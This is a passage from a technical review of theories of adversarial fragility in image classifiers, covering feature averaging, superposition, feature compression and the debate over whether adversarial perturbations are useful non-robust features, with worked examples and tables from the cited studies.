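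Perturbation size is another constraint on this explanation. With k clusters, a perturbation 1/√k of an input's length flips the averaging network's output, which is 10% for 100 clusters. Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations for photographs that were roughly 1% of the image's length. For the averaging network to flip at 1%, the data would need about 10,000 nearly orthogonal clusters.

The assumptions also make the data linearly separable, since the sign of the dot product between an input and the signed sum of the centres is almost always the right label. This is why a network can average its clusters and still be accurate. Many real tasks are too complicated for a linear classifier, and a network can't separate the classes in those tasks by just adding up all the centres. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results also hold with many more clusters, where no linear classifier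 would work.

Their proofs are for two-layer networks, although the maximum-margin theorem applies at any depth. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends that theorem to nearly homogeneous networks, including some with connections that skip layers. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) extends it from gradient flow to training with fixed-size steps on random batches of data, which is closer to how networks are trained in practice. Neither result shows that the KKT points of a deep network are fragile.

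Real training also stops long before the limit. The length of θ grows only like a root of the logarithm of the training time, and the margin improves slowly too. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST at a constant learning rate, its normalized margin was still growing after 10,000 passes through the data. It was then less than a sixth of the margin reached in a second run, where they raised the learning rate as the loss fell.

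Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, calculated the exact convergence rate for a network with two hidden units and two training inputs, −1 and +1. In this case the preference for a large margin favours robustness, because gradient descent moves the boundary towards zero, midway between the inputs. But after t steps the remaining error is proportional to 1/ln(t). In more than a tenth of the runs that fit both inputs from a standard random start, getting the boundary within 0.01 of zero would take more than 10^40 steps.

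The limit is therefore a poor guide to a network's exact boundary at the end of ordinary training, whether the limit is robust or fragile. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues got close to the limit only by continually raising the learning rate until the loss was below 10^(−30). Proofs about finite training times must instead follow the weights step by step.

The choice of optimiser also matters. The fragility proofs use KKT equations for the Euclidean length of θ, which gradient descent keeps small. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that these two optimisers, both commonly used to train large models, favour large margins in other norms if the direction of θ converges and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Adam favours a large margin relative to the largest single parameter, and Muon favours one relative to the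 greatest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The proofs by Frei and colleagues don't cover networks trained with either optimiser, and Vardi and colleagues leave open whether some other optimiser would favour robust networks.

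## Does the same bias appear in deep networks, and can it be changed?

The fragility theorems for two-layer networks describe the solution reached after very long training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed the weights step by step and proved that gradient descent reaches the fragile solution early in training, and that more detailed labels lead it to a robust one. There is less evidence for deep networks.

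### Averaging starts early

Li and colleagues use almost the same clustered data as Frei and colleagues, with k cluster centres of length √d, but their centres are exactly at right angles to each other and the two classes have similar numbers of clusters. The network's output layer is fixed, with half the hidden units counting towards the positive class and half towards the negative. Gradient descent trains the hidden layer from very small random weights.

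After a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, the weight vector of every positive unit is almost exactly a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and the same holds for the negative units and negative centres. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging. The network then labels almost all new inputs correctly, but a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k) makes it mislabel almost all of them. The theorem applies from then until roughly exp(√k) steps, and it doesn't assume that the network has already fitted the data.

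It assumes an input dimension on the order of k¹⁰ and at least on the order of k⁷ training examples. If the constants are 1, ten clusters require ten billion coordinates and at least ten million examples. The effect can occur at much smaller sizes, since Li and colleagues saw averaging after 100 steps in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 coordinates and 1,000 examples.

### Labels for clusters instead of classes

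Li and colleagues then labelled each training example by its cluster. Their new network has k outputs, each with a few hidden units of its own, and a softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. For a two-class answer, they added the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracted those of the negative ones. They proved that gradient descent now aligns each hidden unit with a single cluster centre. The resulting classifier withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor because the centres are only √(2d) apart.

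In the earlier example with 100 clusters and 10,000 coordinates, separate detectors without offsets flipped at a distance of 14 because the attacker could raise fifty negative units slightly and the small changes added up. This network has no offsets either, but its softmax prevents that attack. When the outputs are large, the softmax depends almost entirely on the largest one, so the attacker has to lift a single negative output above the correct one, which takes a perturbation of length 71.

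Cluster labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues constructed a network that labels the clusters correctly but mixes the sum of all the cluster centres in a class into each of that class's outputs. A perturbation of size proportional to √(d/k) makes it misclassify. Gradient descent doesn't produce that network, so its implicit bias favours robust networks when there are k labels, but non-robust ones when there are two.

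### Which layers the experiments trained

To test this on photographs, Li and colleagues merged the first five classes of CIFAR-10 into one class and the other five into another. They trained a deep network from scratch in only one of their two experiments.

The experiment that looked for averaging used a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10. Its final layer was replaced with a small two-layer ReLU network, and only those two new layers were trained. When the ten classes were grouped under two labels, the weights for each label lined up about equally with the average internal features of all five of its classes. With ten labels, each set of weights lined up mainly with the average for its own class. This confirms that averaging can happen at the top of a deep network. But the features came from the earlier training, so the experiment doesn't show that a deep network averages features while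 it is learning them.

The robustness experiment used ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on the two merged CIFAR-10 classes and on odd against even MNIST digits. Networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-class task than those trained with two labels. This is better evidence about deep networks, but the experiment measured only robust accuracy. Ten labels also carry more information than two and could improve robustness in other ways.

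Li and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because they combined the ten outputs without the softmax that the theorem relies on. They added the five positive outputs and subtracted the five negative ones. With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, an averaging network's prediction flips at a distance of about 18 from a cluster centre. With perfectly separated features, the prediction flips at 39 if the network uses the softmax, but at only 23 if it uses the simple sum. The experiment may therefore understate how much separated features improve robustness, or the improvement may have another cause.

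Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are trained with all ten labels, yet they can have zero robust accuracy at the usual radius. Averaging could explain this only if it happens within classes, for instance among different kinds of truck. Sanyal and colleagues got higher robust accuracy with subclass labels, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has shown that averaging within classes accounts for most of the fragility.

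### An activation function that favours single clusters

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two labels and changed the hidden units. Their polynomial ReLU has the output

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. A unit that points at the average of fifty perpendicular centres has a cosine of 1/√50 with each of them, so with p = 3 its response to any one centre is one-fiftieth of an ordinary ReLU's. A unit that points straight at one centre responds to it exactly as an ordinary ReLU would, because the cosine is 1.

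The change also affects what the units learn. When training starts from very small weights, the units first turn and only later grow. While a positive unit turns, each positive centre that activates it pulls it with a strength proportional to the cosine to the power p − 1. Suppose the unit has a cosine of 0.6 with one positive centre and 0.4 with another:

- With p = 1, the two pulls are equal, so the unit turns towards the midpoint.
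- With p = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4. The unit already points that way, so it doesn't turn towards either centre.
- With p = 3, the ratio is 0.36 to 0.16, and the unit turns towards the nearer centre.

Min and Vidal proved two parts of this account. They compared two fixed classifiers for K clusters with centres of length 1. The averaging classifier fails against perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K, while the classifier with a polynomial unit (p of at least 2) for each centre withstands almost any perturbation shorter than 0.71. They also analysed the turning phase on a training set of the exact cluster centres. Ordinary ReLU units near the average direction stay near it, while units with p of at least 3 move away.

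In 2024 it was only a conjecture that full training ends at these two classifiers. Li and colleagues have since proved it for ordinary ReLU networks with a fixed output layer. For the polynomial ReLU, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that gradient flow finds an optimally robust two-layer classifier without training on adversarial examples when the data come from Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres of equal length. At least for such data, the fragility depends on the choice of activation function.

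Averaging also depends on the task. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek et al., 2025) proves that, for one family of regression problems, the averaging solution is a minimum only if the features overlap by more than a sharp threshold. Below the threshold, it is a saddle point, so training can still reduce the error.

On real data, Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden units to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Larger values of p made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate. But the units didn't learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gain. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden features collapse less, meaning they keep more dimensions in use. They saw similar gains on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, but trained only a two-layer network on features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-152. These experiments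 don't show whether the new activation would make a deep network robust if every layer used it.

### A robust boundary that training approaches slowly

Sometimes the bias towards a large margin favours the robust solution, but training approaches that solution very slowly. In the two-unit problem that Smorodinsky and colleagues studied, with inputs at −1 and +1, the boundary approaches its best position, zero, only at a rate of 1/ln(t), where t is training time.

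Let the two units have weights w₁ and w₂ and offsets b₁ and b₂. Once each unit responds to only one of the inputs, the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting values. The denominator grows like ln(t), because updates under the exponential loss shrink as the outputs grow.

If both offsets start at zero, as they usually do, the boundary starts in exactly the right place and training moves it away. With starting weights of 2.8 and −0.3 and a learning rate of 0.3, the update rules put the boundary at about 0.20 after 100 steps. It is still at 0.09 after a million steps and 0.045 after a trillion.

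Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, and it is for anyone who needs the exact optimum, but the loss of robustness is modest. With the boundary at 0.20, an attacker must move the nearer input by 0.80, compared with 1 at best. By comparison, averaging reduced the distance from 71 to 10 in the example with 100 clusters. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to converge no faster, since they can contain this small network, but they prove the rate only for the two-unit case.

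### Feature compression

Other explanations start from how much of the input a network uses. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) observes that a digit classifier reduces 784 pixels to ten numbers, and argues that this compression makes fragility unavoidable. According to *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (2020), networks ignore redundant evidence, which helps them generalise but means an attacker has to change only the little evidence they still use.

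Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) proved theorems based on this idea in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*. In the simplest, the training set has d random points with d coordinates each, and every point is its own class. A linear network outputs exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point withstands perturbations of up to about half that distance, or 39 when d is 3,072.

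The linear network is much less robust. Its output for one class must be zero at the other d − 1 points, so the weights for that output must be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves only one direction. A typical point has a length of √d, or 55, but only about 1 unit of that length lies along this direction. A perturbation whose length does not grow with d can therefore change the answer, and the network's robustness is only about 1/√d of the best possible.

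Every label in this theorem is correct, so this is another case where exact fitting causes fragility without label noise. But the result depends on having as many examples as coordinates. With half as many examples, removing the directions of the other points leaves each point with about half its squared length. The minimum-norm network's prediction would then flip at a distance of about 28, not far below the optimal 39. Another theorem by Gao and colleagues allows 2^d points, but it again covers linear networks whose outputs match their targets exactly.

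For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues compare the straight path from an image to the nearest image of another class with an attacker's path, which follows the gradient. Along the straight path, the network's output changes at a rate equal to the gradient's length times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the path. Along the attacker's path, that cosine is always 1. If the gradient has about the same length on both paths, the attacker's path length equals the straight path's length times the average cosine.

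This argument is nearly a mathematical identity. It applies to any classifier with fairly steady gradients, regardless of why the cosine is small, so it can't show that compression is the root cause.

In small linear networks with 12 input coordinates, the theory predicted 0.33 of the optimal robustness on average, and Gao and colleagues measured 0.36. Their tests of deep networks were much smaller. They took five MNIST images of a 7 and blocked out part of the upper stroke to make each one look like a 1. The attacks had to change the images by 25% to 82% of half the distance between the two versions, and the path calculation gave a close estimate for four of the five.

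They also attacked four ImageNet photographs of springer spaniels. The network answered "Afghan hound" after a change of 6% to 8% of half the distance to the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. The calculation predicted 3% to 8%. But two photographs of dogs also differ in pose and background, so a change much smaller than the distance between them could turn a spaniel into a recognisable hound. That distance therefore overstates how large a change an ideal classifier could withstand.

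### More features than dimensions

A layer can also store more features than it has dimensions, if each feature is a direction and the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at a time.

Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions stores 1,000 features as directions of length 1. The dot product of two of these directions typically has a size of about 0.1. If five other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with a given feature partly cancel and shift the network's reading of it by about 0.2. An attacker who can change all 999 other features by 0.05, each with the sign that helps, shifts the reading by about 5. These changes have a combined length of about 1.6, and a change of the same length to the feature itself would shift the reading by only about 1.6.

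*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that, as superposition formed, small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that this vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains why networks don't filter out all the interference. They can learn negative offsets that suppress small stray signals, but this works only while the total interference stays bounded, and an attacker can push it higher than natural inputs do.

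*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) tested the idea in a task where the correct label can be calculated after any perturbation. Each input coordinate is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network must compress the evidence for k classes into m dimensions. The best perturbation can be calculated from the overlaps between the class directions, and the attacks matched it closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

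The table shows robust accuracy at a radius of 0.2.

| Size of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one.

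Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features were independent, separately trained networks arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into almost the same arrangement.

For image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Some of this difference is due simply to the number of dimensions, because a shift from one class to another has few possible directions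 in two dimensions, so its side effects on other classes are easy to predict.

Robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255 barely changed, from 11.5% with two dimensions to 13.8% with ten. Ordinary accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the share of correctly labelled images that withstood the attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that reduced capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability. Giving the last layer a dimension for every class didn't remove the vulnerability either. Earlier layers may still hold features in superposition, but the experiment doesn't measure those. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for fragility, not that it is necessary.

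Their explanation of why attacks transfer between networks also has a limit. When they fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on ImageNet to nearly 100% accuracy, the class directions were in a different order in each run, so a shared arrangement in the last layer can't explain transfer between networks like these.

### One phenomenon or several?

Feature averaging is a special case of feature compression. In the example with 100 clusters, the averaging network's gradient has a cosine of 0.14 with the direct path to a negative centre, which is the ratio of the two flipping distances, 10 and 71. But stored noise can also produce compression. In the linear model with a million faint coordinates, the fitted vector has a cosine of only about 0.19 with the signal. Because several causes can produce this geometry, finding compression in a deep network wouldn't identify the cause.

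Averaging and superposition are different causes. A network in superposition can still recover its individual features, whereas an averaging network has merged them. Lack of space can't explain averaging, because gradient descent averages even when the network has enough units to give each cluster its own. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a related effect in which compressible networks have a few highly sensitive internal directions. Several of these causes could operate in the same network.

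The two accounts also predict different effects from finer labels. Finer labels should make a network more robust if averaging is the problem, but if superposition is the problem, they could make a network with a narrow layer less robust, because it then has more features to fit into the same space.

A decisive test would train deep networks from scratch on broad classes made up of many known subclasses, for example by merging ImageNet's thousand categories into ten. One group of networks would learn the subclass labels. A control group would have the same number of outputs and the same softmax, but would learn only the broad labels. The experimenters would also vary the width of the layers and the length of training, and measure the smallest perturbation that changes each network's broad answer. The accounts predict different results:

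- **Averaging.** Subclass labels increase the distance. With broad labels, the distance shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of subclasses, and wider layers don't help.
- **Superposition.** Wider layers increase the distance, as long as the network doesn't fill the extra space with new features.
- **Exact fitting.** Networks that stop before they fit every training example are harder to fool than networks that continue, even when both have the same features and the same ordinary accuracy.

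The experimenters would also have to change the features in a trained network, by separating averaged ones or reducing their overlap, while keeping ordinary accuracy the same. If the distance then grew by the predicted amount, the features would be a cause of the fragility. A correlation between features and attacks isn't enough to show this. In Stevinson and colleagues' transformers, that correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16, yet the networks remained about as easy to fool.

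## Are adversarial perturbations useful features of the data?

Feature averaging and superposition both explain adversarial examples by how a network combines features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, proposes that many of the features are themselves fragile. On this view, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the labels of new images. Ordinary training rewards a network for using these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with changes too small for a person to notice.

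### Useful, robust and non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is **useful** if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- It is **robust** if the average stays above zero when an attacker changes every input in the worst allowed way.
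- It is a **non-robust feature** if it is useful but fails the second test.

Suppose an input has three independent coordinates, and the attacker may move it by a distance of 0.2.

| Coordinate | Average value in class y | Standard deviation within a class | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | y | 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.1 × y | 0.05 | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −4 |

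For normally distributed data like these, the most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its class average divided by its variance. The weights are 1 for A, 40 for B and 0 for C. This classifier labels 98.7% of inputs correctly, compared with 84% using A alone. An attack of size 0.2, almost all of it on B, lowers its accuracy to about 9%.

Coordinate C resembles the tail directions of the noise-fitting linear model. Any weight on it fits label errors and has no predictive value. B varies as little as C, and an attacker can exploit a weight on either, so measuring one model's robustness can't show which one makes it vulnerable. But perturbing an input along B adds a weak, real feature of the other class that a second model could learn from, while perturbing it along C adds no information about the class.

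### Taking the fragile features out

The first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues removes non-robust features from CIFAR-10 and then trains a network in the ordinary way:

1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mostly on robust features.
2. For each training image, pick another training image at random. Change its pixels until the network's last internal layer responds to it as it does to the first image.
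3. Give the rebuilt image the first image's label.
4. Train a new network on the rebuilt images, without any attacks, and test it on the original test images.

Features that the robust network does not use come from the randomly chosen starting image, so they are no longer related to the label. As a control, the researchers also rebuilt the images with an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

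| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

The last two rows differ only in which network's features the images preserve, and this difference raises robust accuracy at radius 0.25 from under 1% to 48%. So the same training method and number of parameters can produce a fragile or a moderately robust network, depending on the data.

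The robustness still comes from adversarial training, because an adversarially trained network rebuilt the images, and much of it is lost in the transfer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured 18.9% at radius 0.5, close to the original figure. They quote a robust accuracy of 12.4% against max-norm attacks of 4/255. This test is harder because changing every colour value by 4/255 produces a Euclidean distance of 0.87.

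### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the non-robust features:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and perturb the image until the network assigns it to that class. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly, that is about two of the 255 steps in each colour value.
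3. Relabel the image with the target class. To a person, nearly every label now looks wrong.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

With targets chosen at random, the new network labelled 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, with nine classes and a radius of 3, the corresponding accuracy was 87.9%.

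A second version used a fixed rule that moved every image to the next class in the list, so all the perturbed birds were labelled "cat" and all the perturbed cats were labelled "deer". A network that learned from visible shapes would call a new photograph of a cat a deer. The network trained on these images nevertheless labelled 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and 64.4% of Restricted ImageNet test images correctly.

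This is hard to reconcile with the view that perturbations exploit only fitted noise. If the first network's weakness lay in directions like C, the second network would learn from the perturbations to rely on C, which would not help it classify new photographs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Discussion and Author Responses*. The fixed rule strengthens it, because the visible features were leading the second network towards wrong answers. The perturbations must have contained patterns that identify cats in photographs neither network had seen.

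### Sceptics repeat the experiments

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran both began as sceptics and reproduced the relabelling result. Their objections are about how to interpret it.

In the random-target version, robust features can still help predict the new labels. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but an attack that pushes the feature by 0.1 towards each new label restores a little of it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on only ten features, taken from a robust linear model. The classifier got 23.5% of test images right after training on the random-target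 data, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule data. Robust features therefore explain some of the 63.3% accuracy from random-target training, and probably more than a linear model can detect, but Goh found no sign that they explain the 43.7% from fixed-rule training.

Goh also pointed out that the formal definitions let a feature be useful because of one part and non-robust because of another. In the three-coordinate example, A + 20C predicts the label because of A and is fragile because of C. The fitted vector in the noisy linear model is also such a feature, so even a model that is fragile only because of stored noise has a useful, non-robust feature under these definitions. Engstrom and colleagues accept this but reply that the fixed-rule experiment rules it out as an explanation of their results. An attack on A + 20C would reverse C and leave A almost unchanged,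 so the second network would learn to associate A with the wrong class and do badly on the test set.

In another comment, Eric Wallace trained new networks on images that a first network had misclassified, using its wrong labels, and separately on its labels for images from an unrelated dataset. Both methods also gave useful accuracy on the real test set. Wrong labels can evidently pass on what the first network learned, even without an attack. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this restates their own explanation, since a second network can do well on new images only if the features it picks up from the first predict those images' labels.

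### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations without useful features. He trained ten more networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. At each step, his attack pushed the image towards the target class for the network under attack and towards its original class for the other ten. This cancels what the networks have in common. The table compares this attack with an ordinary one. Both use a max-norm radius of 8/255 and the fixed relabelling rule.

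| Attack | Fools the network it was made for | Has the same effect on a newly trained network | Test accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels. They gave 75.9% of test images the label that the fixed rule would assign.

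Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing a network's other defects won't make it robust. They also think the result supports their theory, because the perturbations that failed to transfer were the ones from which networks learned nothing.

That reply is right, but with the shared features cancelled, the attack still succeeded on 98.6% of images at the same radius. A network that stopped using the shared features might therefore remain just as easy to fool. The remaining weakness is specific to one network and could come from fitted noise, random starting weights or interference between the network's features.

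Nakkiran also built a dataset in which fitting noise causes adversarial examples. Its images are the size of CIFAR-10 images and are either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand max-norm perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of the images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A perturbation of 0.01 could then change its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. The vulnerability appeared only when the data had both pixel noise and wrong labels.

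On the interpolation account, this reproduces the linear result in a deep network. The nearby-label argument does not apply here, because two of these images typically differ by far more than 0.01 in many pixels. But photographs are much more complex than black and white squares, and far fewer than one in ten CIFAR-10 labels are wrong.

### Features for one kind of training

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn in other ways. They rebuilt images with a robust network and with an ordinary one, as in the first experiment, and used them for three kinds of training that need no labels:

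- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features and compared its accuracy with that of the same method on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the images with robust features gave at least 79% of the original accuracy under every method, including ordinary training with labels. The images with non-robust features gave only 31% under the worst method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the corresponding figures were 67% and 13%.

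Attacks also transferred well among three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even if the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training and not real features.

Whether the patterns are "real" depends on the definition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* claims that they predict labels, and the low score of a network trained without labels doesn't contradict that. The images rebuilt with an ordinary network look mostly like the unrelated images they started from. Training a network to fill in patches of these images does little to make it preserve a faint pattern in them, however well the pattern predicts the label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may also miss such patterns because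 of a limitation of human vision, which is poor at picking up fine detail spread over a whole image.

The experiments do count against the stronger claim that the data alone determine which features a network relies on, because the networks had different weaknesses even though every method used the same photographs. Engstrom and colleagues had already said they were not making that claim, noting that some architectures might never learn the fragile features.

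### Why a perturbation can teach

A perturbation looks like noise, so it is surprising that a network can learn to recognise cats from it. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof, for networks with one hidden layer, two classes and training inputs nearly at right angles to one another. After very long training, such a network labels a new input z by the sign of

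the sum over training examples of λ·y·(x·z),

where each λ is a positive weight. The attack that changes this sum fastest points along the sum of λ·y·x. Every perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of the whole training set, in which the images of one class have a plus sign and those of the other a minus sign.

The sum of the perturbed images, each multiplied by its new label, shows what a second network gets from this. Suppose there are 50,000 images of length 14, each with a perturbation of length 0.5, and the new labels are random. The images enter the sum with random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total length of about 14 × √50,000, or 3,100. Each perturbation points towards its new label, so after the multiplication they all point the same way and add up to a length of 25,000. The perturbations therefore dominate the sum, even though they are invisible in any single image.

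The cancellation depends on random labels. If every image gets the opposite of its true label, the images' contributions also add up, and they favor the wrong class. For this case, Kumano and colleagues have to assume that ordinary networks rely mainly on non-robust features. Their theory thus explains the random-target experiment, in which robust features can leak, much better than it explains the fixed-rule experiment, which is the stronger evidence.

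A weighted sum of training examples also includes any examples with wrong labels. One of their tests used random inputs and random labels, so there was no pattern to learn. They trained a first network on these data, added perturbations made from that network to new random inputs, and trained a second network on the result. With 10,000 coordinates and 10,000 perturbed inputs, the second network reproduced 99% of the original labels, although it had not been trained on the original inputs. Perturbations can evidently transfer memorised labels as well as real features.

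The same is true of the noisy linear model. Every attack on it points along the fitted vector, so a new linear model trained on the perturbations alone would recover that vector's direction. Its predictions would have the same sign as the original model's, so it would be just as accurate, even though most of the vector's length is stored noise. Learning from perturbations is therefore weak evidence against fitted noise as an explanation unless the experiment also makes the visible features misleading, as the fixed rule does.

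*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same three researchers, drops the requirement that inputs be nearly at right angles. It covers any data, but only very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime. A perturbation is again a weighted sum of training examples, plus a remainder. Training examples that activate many of the same hidden units as the attacked input get more weight. With the simplest loss, the sum grows with training time and with the square root of the input dimension d, while the remainder stays roughly constant. In high dimensions, the sum therefore makes up most of the perturbation.

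The second network then gives the same answer as the first on any input where simplified versions of the two networks agree and that lies far enough from their boundaries. The required width grows as d², much as in Hao and Zhang's theorem for lazy networks, although 100 units were enough in a test with 100 coordinates. A more basic limitation, which Kumano and colleagues acknowledge, is that the "features" in their theorems are the training images themselves, added pixel by pixel, while deep networks respond to patterns built up over many layers.

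In their earlier experiments, networks trained on perturbed photographs with random targets reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs still did better than guessing on handwritten digits (28%) and clothing (30%), but not on CIFAR-10.

### Transfer and reliance

The feature hypothesis would naturally explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on different photographs of the same classes can learn the same faint patterns, and an attack that reverses a pattern fools all of them. This fits the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation directly by making relabelled images with a ResNet-50 and training five other architectures on them. The architectures that learned most from these images were also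 fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they did not transfer and networks did not learn from them.

Adversarial examples can also transfer between networks for other reasons. Tsilivis and Kempe trained wide networks from three random starts on the same data and found that their gradients nearly coincided. Networks with the same architecture and data would then share weaknesses of any origin, including those that come from fitting noise. Stevinson and colleagues say that explanations based on non-robust patterns yield few quantitative predictions about what a successful attack will look like, unlike their own account, which is based on superposition.

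It is harder to explain why training relies so heavily on fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues answer that training rewards accuracy, whether it comes from robust or fragile features. That explains the three-coordinate example, where B is the best predictor available. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, however, the adversarially trained network's ordinary accuracy was only 4.4 points lower than the ordinary network's, while its robust accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71 points higher. A 4.4-point gain in accuracy doesn't explain why the ordinary network uses fragile features so much that its robust accuracy falls to zero.

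In some problems, a classifier gains no accuracy by using fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a pair of distributions for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile. Similarly, in the averaging example with 100 clusters, gradient descent learns the signed sum of the cluster centres, a useful but non-robust feature, instead of 100 robust ones. The data contain the fragile feature, but the implicit bias of gradient descent is needed to explain why training selects it.

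## Does the geometry of the data explain the fragility?

Training can correct a network only where there is training data. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and most small changes to a photograph produce an input outside that part, unlike anything in the training set. Several explanations of adversarial examples start from this fact instead of from noisy labels or implicit bias.

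### Along the manifold and off it

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, and choosing those values at random almost always gives static rather than a photograph. Natural images lie near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the manifold turns one plausible image into another, for instance by rotating a truck slightly, while moving off it gives an image that no camera would take. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 images and 216 account for 95%.

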